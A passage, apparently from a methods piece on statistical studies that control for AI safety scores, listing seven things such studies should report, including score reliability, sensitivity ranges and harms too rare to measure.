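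Rare harms are also hard to observe after release, so analysts may be unable to test even a score's relevance to the worst outcomes. Carroll's team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

### What a study should report

A study that controls for a safety score should report:

1. How companies decided on access, whether they saw the score or had private information about safety, and whether testers measured the score before that decision.
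2. The estimated effect of access with and without the score, and the slope of the score on access, all with standard errors.
3. The score's reliability and how the researchers estimated it, along with the number of independent test items, the number of failures, the grader and the tools available during the test.
4. Corrected estimates for a plausible range of λ and δ, and how strong any other omitted cause would have to be to change the conclusion.
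5. The results of any validation sample, including how the researchers chose the models and the coefficient on access.
6. The number of models and developers, and how the estimate changes when the researchers leave out each developer in turn.
7. Which harms are too rare for the test or the outcome data to measure.
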